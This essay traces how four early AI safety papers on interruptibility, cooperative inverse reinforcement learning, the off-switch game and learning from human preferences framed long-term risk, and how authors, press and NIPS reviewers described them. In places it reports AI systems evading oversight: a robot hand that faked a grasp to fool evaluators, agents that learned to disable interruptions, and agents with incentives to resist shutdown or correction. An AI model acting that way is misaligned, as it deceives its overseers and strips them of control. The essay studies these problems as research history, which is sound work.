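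Wirth and colleagues also knew of no practical algorithm that could learn from comparisons between trajectories with different starting states. A person might prefer a clip because the agent acted well in it or because it began in a better position. Christiano and colleagues' clips almost never began in the same state, yet their system learned from them on most tasks. Their reward model scores each step, so when a person prefers a clip for its starting position, the model can learn to score that position highly.

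### What the overseer can judge

In the formal version, a person's preferences come from a reward function if she always prefers the clip with the higher total reward. This assumes that she can see whatever the reward depends on. The robot experiments met this condition partly because Christiano and colleagues removed the original penalty on large torques (strong twisting forces at the joints), which a person watching a clip cannot see. This made the test fairer, but a robot's owner might well care about strain on its motors, and comparing clips would not teach the robot to avoid it.

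A policy can also learn behaviour that only looks successful to the people evaluating it. In one of OpenAI's experiments, a robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding the object. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. Such a fix requires somebody to notice the problem. If nobody does, the evaluators will keep preferring the false grasp, the reward model will correctly predict their preference, and more feedback will only reinforce the behaviour.

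Clips of 1 to 2 seconds also leave out anything that happens later. Contractors were told to judge only what they saw. This works in a game where being shot is bad and takes a fraction of a second, but it is harder to apply to a business decision whose effects take a year to appear.

Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, later explicitly stated the underlying assumption that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. They gave yes-or-no questions as an exception, since checking an answer may be as hard as finding it, and suggested that asking for an explanation would help. For tasks too complex for people to evaluate, they proposed *recursive reward modelling*, in which agents trained on easier tasks help people judge the next agent, though they did not guarantee that this would work.

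The method also does not address shutdown. The online version, but not the NIPS version, describes the method as a special case of CIRL in which the human can only state preferences. But unlike a CIRL robot, the policy ignores uncertainty about what the human wants and maximises the average of the three reward models. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, it therefore has no incentive to wait for a person's decision. The Atari agents learned with A2C, the same on-policy algorithm that learned to disable its interruptions in *AI Safety Gridworlds*.

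Researchers still use the loop, sometimes with a model as the judge instead of a person. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a vision-language model compares scenes from a simulated robot arm's attempts at a task, and its answers train the reward model. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) write in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* that reinforcement learning with numerical rewards is widely used to align machine learning systems with users' preferences, but that comparisons can express some goals that such rewards cannot. For example, if a person prefers clip A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of total rewards can fit all three answers.

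## How the abstracts, introductions and terms present the safety concern

The four introductions differ widely in how soon they raise the long-term concern. *The Off-Switch Game* raises it at once, while *Safely Interruptible Agents* leaves it to the last paragraph of its introduction. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* fall in between.

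| | Interruptibility | Cooperative game | Off switch | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of the introduction | Reinforcement learning agents learn to maximise a reward function | Wiener's warning about the purpose put into a machine | 150-plus years of debate about AI risk, then Turing | Recent successes of reinforcement learning came where the reward function was clear |
| First sign of the long-term concern | Last paragraph of the introduction | Wiener's warning; "long-term implications" in the second paragraph | Opening sentences of the abstract and introduction | Second paragraph of the introduction |
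| Cited for it | Omohundro, Bostrom | Wiener, Bostrom | Turing, Omohundro, Russell, Soares and colleagues | Bostrom, Russell, Amodei and colleagues |
| Everyday example | A warehouse robot in the rain | A vacuum robot; making coffee | Fetching coffee; a toddler in a self-driving car | Cleaning a table; scrambling an egg |
| Stated contribution | A way to interrupt learning agents, a definition of safe interruptibility, results for standard algorithms | A formal definition of value alignment as a cooperative game | A robot needs uncertainty about its objective to want to keep its off switch | Scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning |

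### From the opening line to the last paragraph

Orseau and Armstrong begin with the ordinary difficulty of designing reward functions, using the example of a program that learned to pause a game of Tetris forever to avoid losing. They then discuss robots that might break themselves while learning, followed by the warehouse. They write that "some people have also expressed concerns" about a "superintelligent" agent resisting shutdown only after listing the paper's three main contributions, which do not include the theorem that addresses this concern.

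When they prove that theorem, they give a different reason for it, calling it "a more interesting question" than the results for Q-learning and Sarsa because it covers many more environments. The word "superintelligent" does not appear again. In their conclusion, they recommend interruptibility for stopping a misbehaving robot before it does something irreversible, getting a robot out of a delicate situation, or borrowing it for another task.

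Orseau and Armstrong may have put "superintelligent" in quotation marks simply to mark a borrowed or loose term, not out of embarrassment. They do the same with "compensatory rewards", and with "decides" when they describe what an interrupted agent appears to do. The order of the introduction is better evidence that they presented superintelligence as a side issue.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the long-term and short-term cases for their work in one sentence. They write that solving value alignment has "long-term implications for the future of AI and its relationship to humanity" and also helps now in designing usable AI systems. They then mention self-driving cars and personal assistants. The sentence on value alignment cites Bostrom's *Superintelligence* for the long-term case, but readers who did not know the book could not tell from the sentence how bad the implications might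 be.

*The Off-Switch Game* is far more direct. Its introduction suggests that switching off an advanced AI system may be no easier than beating AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program, at Go. According to the paper, the debate about shutdown has relied largely on informal arguments, and to explore whether those arguments are valid "we need to define a formal decision problem". Its sources for the debate include a news article and a public discussion at a think tank. When the paper introduces the game's two players, it adds in parentheses that they could represent, at the extreme, "the human race and the sum total of all AI systems". It also lists deception and physical coercion among the complications that this simple game is meant to represent.

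This paper is also the only one of the four that does not cite Bostrom, so whether a paper cites *Superintelligence* is a poor measure of how openly it states the concern.

Christiano and colleagues first present unclear goals as an obstacle to using reinforcement learning more widely. They then write that the same difficulty underlies "recent concerns about misalignment" between people's values and the objectives of reinforcement learning systems, and that communicating people's actual objectives would be a significant step towards addressing these concerns. Neither the paper's abstract nor the slightly different one on the NIPS programme page mentions them. The paper's last sentence returns to the subject indirectly, with the hope that powerful systems will serve "complex human values rather than low-complexity goals", but does not describe what might happen if they served the simple goals.

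### Counting the vocabulary

A count of four terms in the abstracts and main texts, leaving out the reference lists, gives a very different picture:

| Term | Interruptibility | Cooperative game | Off switch | Preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "value alignment" | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| "corrigible" or "incorrigible" | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| "risk" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| "safe", "safer", "safely" or "safety" | about 44 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

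"Safely Interruptible Agents" raises the long-term concern later than the other papers do, but it uses "safe" and related words far more often than any of them. Nearly all of these uses are part of the technical term "safely interruptible" and its variants. The exceptions include a remark about leading the agent into "a safer situation" and another about physical safety during learning. "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" contains none of the counted words, though it does discuss misalignment.

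The cooperative game paper never uses the word "safe". Hadfield-Menell and colleagues cite an investigation of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal, but only to support the point that inaccurate assumptions about users are notorious for exposing bugs in software.

Two of the papers use the vocabulary of the safety concern almost entirely outside their mathematics. All nine uses of "value alignment" in the cooperative game paper come before the section that defines the game. From that section on, the paper discusses rewards, policies and beliefs. In *The Off-Switch Game*, both mentions of risk are in opening sentences, and every use of "corrigible" or "incorrigible" is in the discussion of related work. Orseau and Armstrong, however, defined "safely interruptible" exactly and used it in their theorems.

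"Corrigible" also took on a narrower meaning. Soares and colleagues used it for an agent that lets its makers correct it as well as switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* defines corrigible agents as those that allow themselves to be switched off.

### Where "value alignment" came from

Stuart Russell did more than anyone to bring the phrase into academic AI. In late 2014 he wrote a comment for Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers. He argued that the main concern about AI was its ability to make high-quality decisions, not "spooky emergent consciousness". The problem, he wrote, was that a machine's utility function "may not be perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". The Future of Humanity Institute, where Armstrong worked, republished the comment as a description of its own position.

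Russell concluded that AI researchers should change their goal from building pure intelligence to building intelligence provably aligned with human values. He compared this to nuclear fusion, where researchers treat containment as an intrinsic part of the work, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk*.

The idea of value alignment is older than the phrase. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of Russell's comment, *AI value alignment problem / AI goal alignment problem*, pointed out that the 2009 edition of Russell's textbook with Norvig had already covered "friendly AI", an earlier name for much the same goal.

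By 2015, "alignment" had become the name of a research topic. Answering Edge's annual question that year, about machines that think, Russell wrote that "research on value alignment is well worth pursuing". He argued that misaligned values combined with increasingly capable machines could cause problems, "perhaps even species-ending problems", and that domestic robots and self-driving cars would need to share many human values much sooner.

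This short answer already contains much of the introduction to the cooperative game paper. Russell suggested inverse reinforcement learning as a possible method and used the example of the robot that learns that its owner wants coffee without coming to want coffee itself. The robot instead learns "to play a part in the multiagent decision problem" so as to maximise human values. The 2016 paper precisely defined that part as a player in a game.

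The game's name may be nearly as old. Russell put "Cooperative IRL" under the heading "Value alignment" in an undated set of slides, *The Long-Term Future of (Artificial) Intelligence*. The slides share several points with the 2015 answer and describe the game differently from the 2016 paper, so they probably predate the paper. In the slides, the machine would learn a multi-agent reward function whose Nash equilibria gave humans the best payoff. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The 2016 game instead gives both players the human's reward.

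The slides also list two items that the paper leaves out. One is a risk-averse agent that explores cautiously. The other is an analysis of how much humans could lose, based on the machine's intelligence and the error in its estimate of their payoff. That analysis would have directly addressed the worry that a small mistake is more dangerous in a more capable machine. The 2016 paper measures how much reward a mistaken robot loses in a grid simulation, but it does not vary the robot's intelligence.

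The phrase soon spread beyond Russell's writing. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project gave him more than $5.5 million for a new centre at Berkeley, and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, listed value alignment among the centre's main objectives. In January 2017, *The Value Alignment Problem's Problem*, a post on Duck of Minerva, an academic blog about world politics, linked the phrase to Russell.

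### From the values of the human race to θ

In his answer for Edge, Russell wrote about human values in general. He warned that people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed, and that their values vary by region. He expected value alignment to turn moral philosophy into "a key industry sector".

The cooperative game paper keeps some of this breadth in the opening of its abstract, where an autonomous system needs to align its values with those of "the humans in its environment". But the formal definition has only one human, with reward parameter $\theta$, so it leaves out conflict between people's values, which many would consider the hardest part of the problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a group of people with competing objectives as an interesting extension.

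This change is easy to miss because "values" in everyday English are a person's principles, while "value" in reinforcement learning is expected reward. The abstract's first sentence uses both meanings: the system must align its "values" with people's in order to help maximise "value" for them. A year later, *The Off-Switch Game* described the problem as one actor needing to align its "value function" with another's, which keeps only the technical meaning.

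Russell later explained that he had meant "value" in the technical sense. In Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, he defines it as roughly the same as utility, which measures how desirable anything is, "from pizza to paradise". He wants machines that "give me the right pizza and don't accidentally destroy the human race". To avoid confusion, he recommends talking about human preferences instead of values.

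On this account, the 2016 paper lost nothing when it replaced values with a reward function. This fits his earlier remark about moral philosophy, since a utility function can include moral preferences. It does not remove the difficulty he raised in the same answer, that real people are inconsistent. The human in the model has a fixed reward function and knows it exactly, so she is consistent by definition.

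Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example in which a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. In 2015, Russell had called a machine that turns the reachable universe into paperclips a "well-known example" of badly aligned goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do not explain their choice of products, and the calculation would work equally well with pens and pencils, so readers cannot tell from the text alone whether they intended an allusion.

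### Subject keywords, then and now

The papers' keywords describe their methods. IJCAI's three keywords for *The Off-Switch Game* all fall under the heading "Agent-based and Multi-agent Systems". NIPS listed the cooperative game paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues under ranking and preference learning, game theory and econometrics, and active learning. It listed the paper by Christiano and colleagues under robotics, reinforcement learning, decision and control, game playing, and ranking and preference learning.

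None of these keywords refers to safety or alignment. The two NIPS papers share only preference learning, and someone browsing under reinforcement learning would not have found the cooperative game. Conferences commonly use subject areas to match papers with reviewers, so labels like these would tend to send a paper about shutdown to an expert on cooperative games. Such an expert suits a paper whose main claims are theorems about a game, but may never have thought about whether the game is a good model of shutdown.

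The labels are weak evidence of what the authors wanted to emphasise, because they may have had no safety category to choose. By 2025, the NeurIPS call for papers gave safety as an example under the social and economic aspects of machine learning, and the AAAI conference had a special track on AI alignment. A paper like *The Off-Switch Game* could now go to reviewers who work on the safety concern it addresses.

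### Muted for reviewers, or ordinary introductions?

The authors may have toned down the concern in the milder passages to get past sceptical reviewers. The best evidence is that Russell wrote of "species-ending problems" in 2015, while the paper he co-wrote a year later refers to "long-term implications". Both passages make the same argument for the same research, but the version for a technical conference is much blander.

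In the LessWrong discussion, another commenter suggested that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that worked on long-term AI risk, could attract more interest from industry and academia by presenting goal alignment as a well-defined subfield "unrelated to the whole 'fate of humanity'-thing". He called this "just a branding suggestion". The interruptibility paper lists MIRI as one of Armstrong's affiliations, but the discussion doesn't identify the commenter as an author of any of the four papers or show that any of their authors took his advice.

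The other explanation is that these are ordinary introductions, which begin with whatever the paper is mainly about. The interruptibility paper is mostly about standard learning algorithms, so it begins with reinforcement learning and leaves superintelligence until later. The preferences paper offers a method for any task whose goal is hard to write down, and scrambling an egg and cleaning a table are good examples. *The Off-Switch Game* is about whether a machine would let people switch it off, so it could hardly avoid raising the safety concern.

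This explanation accounts better for the differences between the papers. The same four people wrote the cooperative game paper and *The Off-Switch Game*, which states the concern in its opening sentences. If they generally hid it from reviewers, they stopped within a year. IJCAI still accepted the paper, so at least one main track did not require authors to hide the concern.

Some of the milder wording also appears in texts that did not have to pass conference review. Russell had already paired the long-term reason with self-driving cars in his answer for Edge. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, a site for general readers, he introduced value alignment with the same quotation from Wiener that opens the cooperative game paper. The longer online version of the preferences paper by Christiano and colleagues adds explanations, the cost of an experiment and the instructions to contractors, but its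 passage on misalignment is the same as in the NIPS version, so a page limit does not explain why that passage is so short.

Readers who already knew the subject could recognize the safety concern even in the blander wording. A review of NIPS 2016 on the Future of Life Institute's website listed the cooperative game paper first among papers "relevant to long-term AI safety" and said it addressed the value alignment problem. A conference reviewer who didn't know the term "value alignment" could read the same introduction and think the paper was about teaching household robots.

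The acknowledgements in the printed versions also contain hints of the safety concern. Orseau and Armstrong thank "many people at FHI, MIRI and Google DeepMind", and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge support from the Future of Life Institute. Reviewers may not have seen these lines, because conferences with anonymous review ask authors to leave them out of the submitted version.

The overall shape of each introduction probably follows from its subject, though the authors may have softened individual sentences for a technical audience. The wording alone cannot confirm that they did, because a writer who fears a hostile reviewer and one who wants to get to the theorem can produce the same sentence. It also cannot show that mild wording helped, since all four papers were successful and a fair test would need similar papers that conferences rejected. The reviewers may also have read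 different wording, since authors revise their papers after review.

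## What the authors said about their aims outside the papers

Only one of the authors' public statements from 2016 to 2023 about the four papers appears to mention peer review. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, first author of the cooperative game paper and *The Off-Switch Game*, made it in 2021 on AXRP, a podcast about research on existential risk from AI. He said that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) helps to formalise the limits on how well people can communicate their goals. When the host, Daniel Filan, replied that he hadn't got this from the paper, Hadfield-Menell agreed that it might not be there. He said it was probably one of the paper's motivations, but not something that could "get through peer review in 2015".

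He explained that anyone who specifies an AI system is in effect choosing the right response to every observation the system might receive, and nobody can think all of those through. People can therefore supply only a limited amount of what he called normative information, which concerns how to value outcomes, whereas a system can learn how the world works by observing it. He thought a gut feeling about this imbalance drives much of the concern about existential risk. The published game does not limit normative information in this way, because its human knows exactly what she wants and can plan perfectly.

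Hadfield-Menell made the remark in passing, five years later, to listeners who already shared the concern, so it is weak evidence about what happened in 2016. It suggests that the authors left out a speculative argument, but not that they hid the risk, since their introduction cites Wiener and Bostrom. He did not say that they chose a game to get past reviewers, and none of the authors describes choosing a formalism for that reason.

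### Repairing the standard model

In a 2018 interview for the Future of Life Institute, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, Hadfield-Menell gave other reasons for the form the work took. He said he was a doctoral student working on robotics when Russell, his adviser, came back from a sabbatical and started talking about value alignment and existential risk. They came to see misspecified objectives as "a bug in the theory". A Markov decision process (MDP) takes its reward function as given, which he said had helped the field make progress but had also "put blinders on the field" about the importance of getting the objective right.

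Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that CIRL was meant to be the minimal extension of an MDP to two players, a human and a robot that doesn't know the human's objective. In the Future of Life Institute's *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2019), he defended simplifications such as treating people's preferences as fixed, without claiming that they really are. The aim was to find "a related problem to the one that we're really faced with" on which researchers could make technical progress.

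This is the closest any of the authors comes to describing how long-term concerns were translated into standard formalisms. He gives tractability and a flaw in existing theory as his reasons. But a small change to a familiar model is also easy for reviewers to judge, so an author thinking mainly about reviewers might have written the same paper.

In the 2019 interview, Hadfield-Menell said that he had found it incredibly difficult to convey the paper's purpose. He had since "come around to the point of view" that it proposed a new definition of rationality. On this view, AI researchers had borrowed from economics the ideal of an agent that is good at achieving its own goals, while CIRL was about what it would mean for a human and a robot to be rational together. This is better evidence of how he understood the paper in 2019 than of why he helped to write it.

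When asked in the same interview what students should take from CIRL, he said that they did not need to worry about powerful AI to find the research worthwhile, because it was also basic research into artificial intelligence. The cooperative game paper similarly justifies the work both as a response to concerns about powerful AI and as basic research. He evidently did not reserve this argument for sceptical reviewers, since he was speaking at a conference on beneficial artificial general intelligence, where few people would have needed reassurance.

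### An argument aimed at sceptics

*The Off-Switch Game* was more openly meant to persuade. Hadfield-Menell said on AXRP that Russell had been speaking to AI researchers about existential risk and found that they often brought up the possibility of switching a machine off. It seemed clear to the authors that a machine with a task has an incentive to stay on, but other researchers were not recognising this. The authors also wanted to "translate some of those ideas" about corrigibility from Soares and colleagues into a game like CIRL.

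The wish to persuade helps explain why the game is so small, since Hadfield-Menell valued models he could explain to non-technical friends. He also explained why the robot, oddly, decides whether the human gets to use the switch. To measure the robot's incentive to accept oversight, the authors had to give it a way to avoid oversight. In the 2018 interview for the Future of Life Institute, he called the game "a simple model of an existential risk setting", and the published paper is almost as direct about this.

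When Filan asked whether the paper had convinced people, Hadfield-Menell answered, "Not really". He thought its opponents had moved on to other matters. He said existential risk had become less of a "taboo subject" among AI researchers since 2015, arguably in part because of papers like this one. He believed many of the opponents had wanted to protect research funding from another collapse like the one that followed the hype of the 1980s. This is one side's view of the other's motives, and he directed listeners to a long critique by the roboticist Rodney Brooks for a different view.

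The mathematics also showed that if a person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot with a good model of what the person wants will do better by deciding when to obey than by always obeying. This raised the question of why anyone would want a reliable off switch. Hadfield-Menell and Smitha Milli studied this in a follow-up paper, *Should Robots be Obedient?*, in which a simulated person repeatedly tells a robot which of ten actions to take. When the researchers hid enough of the features that the person cared about, the robot could disobey in the first round and remain confidently wrong. Adding irrelevant features did little harm.

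Hadfield-Menell concluded that people want an off switch because they expect to have left something important out of what they told the robot. *The Off-Switch Game* had excluded this problem by assuming that the robot's beliefs about the action's value were sound.

By 2021, he described assistance games as mainly an analytical tool, and told AXRP that designing current systems as solutions to such games "will not meaningfully reduce x-risk on its own". He thought the methods of the time could not track uncertainty about objectives well enough in a system powerful enough to be a threat.

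### The big red button

The aims of the interruptibility paper are better documented from the time, because two of the institutions behind it announced it before the conference. MIRI, where Armstrong was a research associate, called the paper "a new angle of attack on the problem of corrigibility" on 1 June 2016, though the words "corrigible" and "incorrigible" do not appear in it. MIRI explained that corrigibility is mainly meant to stop superintelligent systems with the wrong goals from resisting correction, so that designers could approach an AI's values by trial and error.

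MIRI presented interruptibility as an attempt to formalise only "one piece" of corrigibility. Orseau and Armstrong dealt with people intervening in an agent's everyday behaviour rather than changing its goals, which earlier work on utility indifference had addressed.

The Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong's employer, used more practical examples in its announcement, which the Oxford Martin School also published on 8 June 2016 as *Researchers collaborate with Google DeepMind on artificial intelligence safety*. Engineers training a Mars rover on Earth might switch it off whenever it goes out of bounds, carry it back to the start and switch it on again. They would not want it to learn to plan around these interruptions, because nobody could carry it back on Mars. Nor would anyone want a delivery vehicle to learn to behave differently when watched.

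The rover example does not quite fit the theorems, which cover a robot that drives itself back but not one that an engineer carries.

Armstrong's comments in the announcement were broader than the paper. He said that any agent tends to avoid changes to its values, and that interruptibility and corrigibility allow people to make such changes without the agent resisting. But the agents in the paper keep the same reward function, and people override only their actions. MIRI's distinction between goals and behaviour describes the result more accurately.

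Armstrong also said there was "relatively little awareness of these problems in the wider machine learning community". This is the clearest statement from the time of how an author saw the paper's likely audience. It would help explain why the paper begins with ordinary robots and leaves superintelligence for later, but he did not make that connection.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" describes an operator pressing "the big red button" in its abstract. Newsweek made stronger claims than the paper, presenting the button as Google's answer to Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence. It wrote that the methods "could one day save the world" and described the framework as a way to prevent advanced machines from ignoring commands to turn off. However, the framework does not protect the button itself, and it assumes a correct reward function, which Newsweek did not mention.

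Business Insider's *Google has developed a 'big red button'* had a similar headline but a more accurate article. It reported that Q-learning was already safely interruptible, that Sarsa needed a modification, and that the authors did not know whether every algorithm could be made safely interruptible. The researchers were not immediately available for interview, so the reporter seems to have got this from the paper. Orseau did speak to The Week for *This is how scientists are working to prevent a robot rebellion*, saying that no system would ever be "foolproof" and calling the work one of the first steps.

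### Making human feedback look practical

OpenAI and DeepMind announced the preferences paper in June 2017, and both put safety first. In the OpenAI post, Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray begin by calling the removal of hand-written goals a step towards "building safe AI systems". They warn that getting a complex goal slightly wrong can lead to dangerous behaviour. At the end, they say the two organisations plan to keep working together on topics related to "long-term AI safety" and invite readers to join OpenAI's safety team.

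The paper begins with the successes of reinforcement learning and turns to misalignment in its second paragraph. Comparing it with the post is more informative than a later interview, because two of the paper's authors helped write both texts in the same year. They moved the same concern to suit each audience. But the post was partly a recruitment notice for a safety team, so its emphasis is no more neutral than the paper's.

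The post also described the robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, an experiment not included in the paper. It is a clearer example of a system misleading its overseers than anything in the paper, but the authors did not explain why they used it only in the post. In the DeepMind announcement, Leike and colleagues called people's ability to spot and correct unwanted behaviour "a crucial part of any safety system", and recommended *Concrete Problems* as background. Amodei was more cautious with reporters. According to The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), he said the results were limited to very simple environments.

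Christiano gave the fullest account of why the authors did this work much later, in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the current name for methods of this kind. Since 2015, Christiano had believed that the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate its actions by their expected consequences, and to train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected simple versions to run into trouble because consequences are hard to judge, and because a system might behave well until it could do harm too quickly for anyone to stop it.

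Christiano wanted to work on those deeper problems, but most machine learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 were not interested in them. They thought training on expensive human judgements was impractical for "more boring reasons", and many alignment researchers agreed. He worked on the method partly to remove this objection. That fits the paper's emphasis on scale and on how few comparisons and hours of human time each task needed.

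Christiano had considered using only synthetic feedback, which would have been enough to show that a system could learn from a practical number of answers. Amodei, then his manager, convinced him that it would be "more compelling" to use human feedback immediately. Christiano thus explained a design decision by how convincing the result would be, but he did not say whom they hoped to convince, and reviewers would have been only one possible audience.

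His goal also went beyond robots and Atari games. In mid-2017 he and a colleague tried the method on a language model, but the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up. He had hoped to finish a language version in the first half of 2018, but the team completed its first one in 2019.

Christiano wrote in January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, to defend the research against safety researchers who thought it had done more harm than good, so he had a reason to stress its safety purpose. The posts from June 2017 support what he said about that purpose, but his account of the conversations with sceptical researchers relies on his memory.

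Jan Leike and his colleagues explained why they worked within reinforcement learning in their 2018 paper on reward modelling, where they wrote that the framework could express "essentially all economically valuable tasks that can be done on a computer". They wanted a method that would keep working for superhuman agents and would cost no more than the alternatives, so that nobody would have an incentive to build unaligned agents. They also hoped that a well-learned reward would remove a whole class of problems at once, a claim the 2017 paper does not make. These problems included agents' resistance to being switched off, for which they cited both the interruptibility paper and *The Off-Switch Game*.

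### How NIPS looked to a safety researcher

Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI safety researcher and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wrote reports on both NIPS conferences for its website. In *AI Safety Highlights from NIPS 2016*, Krakovna (2016) listed six papers relevant to long-term safety at a conference of almost 6,000 people. Only two were in the main conference: the cooperative game paper and one on how a learning agent can explore without getting into irreversible situations.

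The other four were at workshops. Armstrong and Leike wrote one on agents that might manipulate the process by which they learn their reward. Another was a poster by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and Russell on the drawbacks of making robots too compliant in the off-switch game. All four main-track papers therefore had authors who were still presenting safety work at workshops.

Krakovna also summarised the interruptibility paper as formalising what it means to "incentivize an agent to obey shutdown signals". This overstates the result, because the paper gives the agent no reason to obey such signals. Even a sympathetic specialist could mistake the formal result for something closer to the original concern.

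A year later, Krakovna (2018) wrote in *Deep Safety* that near-term AI safety was "now mainstream" and long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream". Her near-term examples included fairness and security. For long-term safety, she listed four papers under value alignment, including the preferences paper, which never uses that term. She also described the Aligned AI workshop as more focused on the long term than its predecessors.

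Krakovna worked in the field and wanted it to grow, and she had thanked Leike for comments on the first report. Her impressions are weak evidence of what reviewers thought. She also recorded the end of the NIPS 2017 keynote by Pieter Abbeel, a co-author of the cooperative game paper and *The Off-Switch Game*. He asked how people could make sure that AI systems shared their values, because "at some point, they might be smarter than us".

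## What the NIPS 2016 reviewers said about the cooperative game paper, and what changed

NIPS (2016) published four anonymous reviews of the cooperative game paper. They treat the paper as a contribution to robot learning or to cooperation between humans and robots. None of them mentions safety, long-term risk or the term "value alignment", although the second sentence of the paper's abstract proposes a formal definition of value alignment.

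### The public record

NIPS began publishing the reviews of accepted papers in 2013, as the blogger danieltakeshi noted in *Make the Best Peer Reviews Public* (2015). Reviewers knew about this in advance from NIPS's *Reviewer Instructions*. In its *Call for Papers* (2016), NIPS promised to publish the meta-reviews too, in which an area chair, who manages a batch of submissions, usually sums up the case for a decision, but its *Author / Submission / Reviewer Instructions* (2016) mention only the reviews. The paper's page has the reviews, each with a confidence rating, but no scores, author reply or meta-review.

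Only the reviewers' written comments on the cooperative game paper are public, so the record lacks other material that NIPS used to make its decisions. As von Luxburg, Guyon and colleagues explain in *The review process for NIPS 2016* (2016), reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 5 on technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity. Area chairs then made decisions in pairs, without a cut-off score, and relied heavily on the written comments, the authors' reply and the discussion among reviewers. Papers received about six reviews on average, so some reviews of this one may be missing, or it may have had fewer.

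*Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) describes other parts of the process that left no public trace. Authors could address part of their reply to the area chairs alone. The area chairs also knew who the authors were, so they would have seen Russell's name, which the reviewers were not supposed to know. (NIPS let authors post their papers online during review and asked reviewers not to look for them.) There is no evidence that Russell's name affected the decision, but the reviews alone cannot explain why the paper was accepted.

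Reviewers could also edit their reviews after reading the authors' reply. Shah and colleagues found that scores changed at this stage in 1,193 of 12,154 reviews, about a tenth. They could not check how often the comments changed, because nobody had kept an earlier copy. The published comments may therefore include changes made after the reply.

The four reviewers probably formed their first opinions separately. In *Concluding Thoughts on Reviewing for NIPS 2016* (2016), danieltakeshi recalled being unable to see other reviews before submitting. A private forum opened afterwards, but most reviewers had little interest in long discussions.

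There are no known public reviews of *Safely Interruptible Agents* or *The Off-Switch Game*. In its *Reviewing Criteria* (2016), UAI asked reviewers to describe a paper's strengths and weaknesses for the programme chairs and senior committee. NIPS promised to publish reviews only for papers it accepted, so the record also leaves out any safety papers it rejected.

### What the reviewers thought the paper was about

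Reviewers 1 to 4 all described the paper's mathematics fairly. Reviewer 1 summarised the paper as a model for "learning from demonstration problems". Reviewer 2 described it as a general framework for cooperation between a human and a robot, with inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) and optimal teaching as special cases. Reviewer 3 described a setting in which both players try to maximise the human's reward and the robot must infer that reward. Reviewer 4 described the paper as a game model of cooperative learning.

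Three of the four reviewers liked the model. Reviewer 1 thought the model seemed novel and could be useful where a learner can interact with its teacher. Reviewer 2 had a "quite mixed" opinion of the paper but liked the framework and the insight it gave. Reviewer 3 thought the model could have practical impact. Reviewer 4 found the paper well written but doubted its technical quality and novelty.

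The only indirect reference to the safety concern in the reviews is a comment about the King Midas analogy. Reviewer 3 suggested saying more about the analogy because some readers might not know it, but did not comment on the worry it illustrates.

Reviewer 3 also came closest to asking whether the game was a good model of anything. The reviewer wrote that the theorems did not seem especially deep, so the paper's main value would depend on how realistic or important the model was. Reviewer 3 therefore asked for an explanation of why the model was important, a description of real-world situations it captures, and a motivating example much earlier than page 6. A reader worried about advanced AI would have had an obvious answer to why the model mattered, but Reviewer 3 either did not see it in the paper or wanted something more concrete.

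Other readers did notice the concern with alignment. In August 2016, before the final version was due, one reader posted notes on the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. The notes begin with the need to make sure that AI's interests align with ours, and later mention the "value-alignment problem" by name. The reader also made one of the reviewers' criticisms, that the grid experiments are far from any real-world setting.

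The review form may partly explain why the reviewers didn't mention long-term risk. Its question about potential impact left room for the subject, but the reviewers who discussed impact took it to mean usefulness for robots that learn from people. They may also have thought it was not their job to judge the larger motives in a paper's introduction.

NIPS had no subject area for safety either. Von Luxburg and colleagues list 62 areas, and the nearest is an application area for privacy, anonymity and security. The three keywords on the programme page for the poster by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues all come from this list, so the authors could not have labelled it a safety paper. To match papers with reviewers, the conference's software used these areas and also compared each paper's text with the reviewers' academic profiles.

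All four reviewers rated themselves "confident", the middle of three levels, meaning they had read everything and understood it reasonably well, rather than "expert", the level for people who knew the area. Seniority may partly explain this, because Shah and colleagues found that junior reviewers tended to report lower confidence than senior ones.

None of the reviewers complained that the paper was speculative or alarmist. Hadfield-Menell later said that one of its motivating arguments could not "get through peer review in 2015", but by his own account that argument was probably not in the paper, so the reviewers would have had no chance to object to it.

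### Objections to the theory

Reviewer 2 called the theoretical results "quite straightforward" and some of the proofs "a bit hand wavy". The first criticism is fair. Theorem 1 applies a construction that Nayyar and colleagues had already published, Theorem 2 is a small extension of another known result, and the proof of Theorem 3 needs only one example. The paper's main contribution is its definition of the game, which a reviewer cannot check the way they would check a proof.

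Reviewer 4's objections were potentially more damaging, because the call for papers listed wrong proofs among the "fatal flaws" for which NIPS might reject a paper without considering its other merits. The proofs were in the supplementary material, which reviewers did not have to read, but Reviewers 2 and 4 did.

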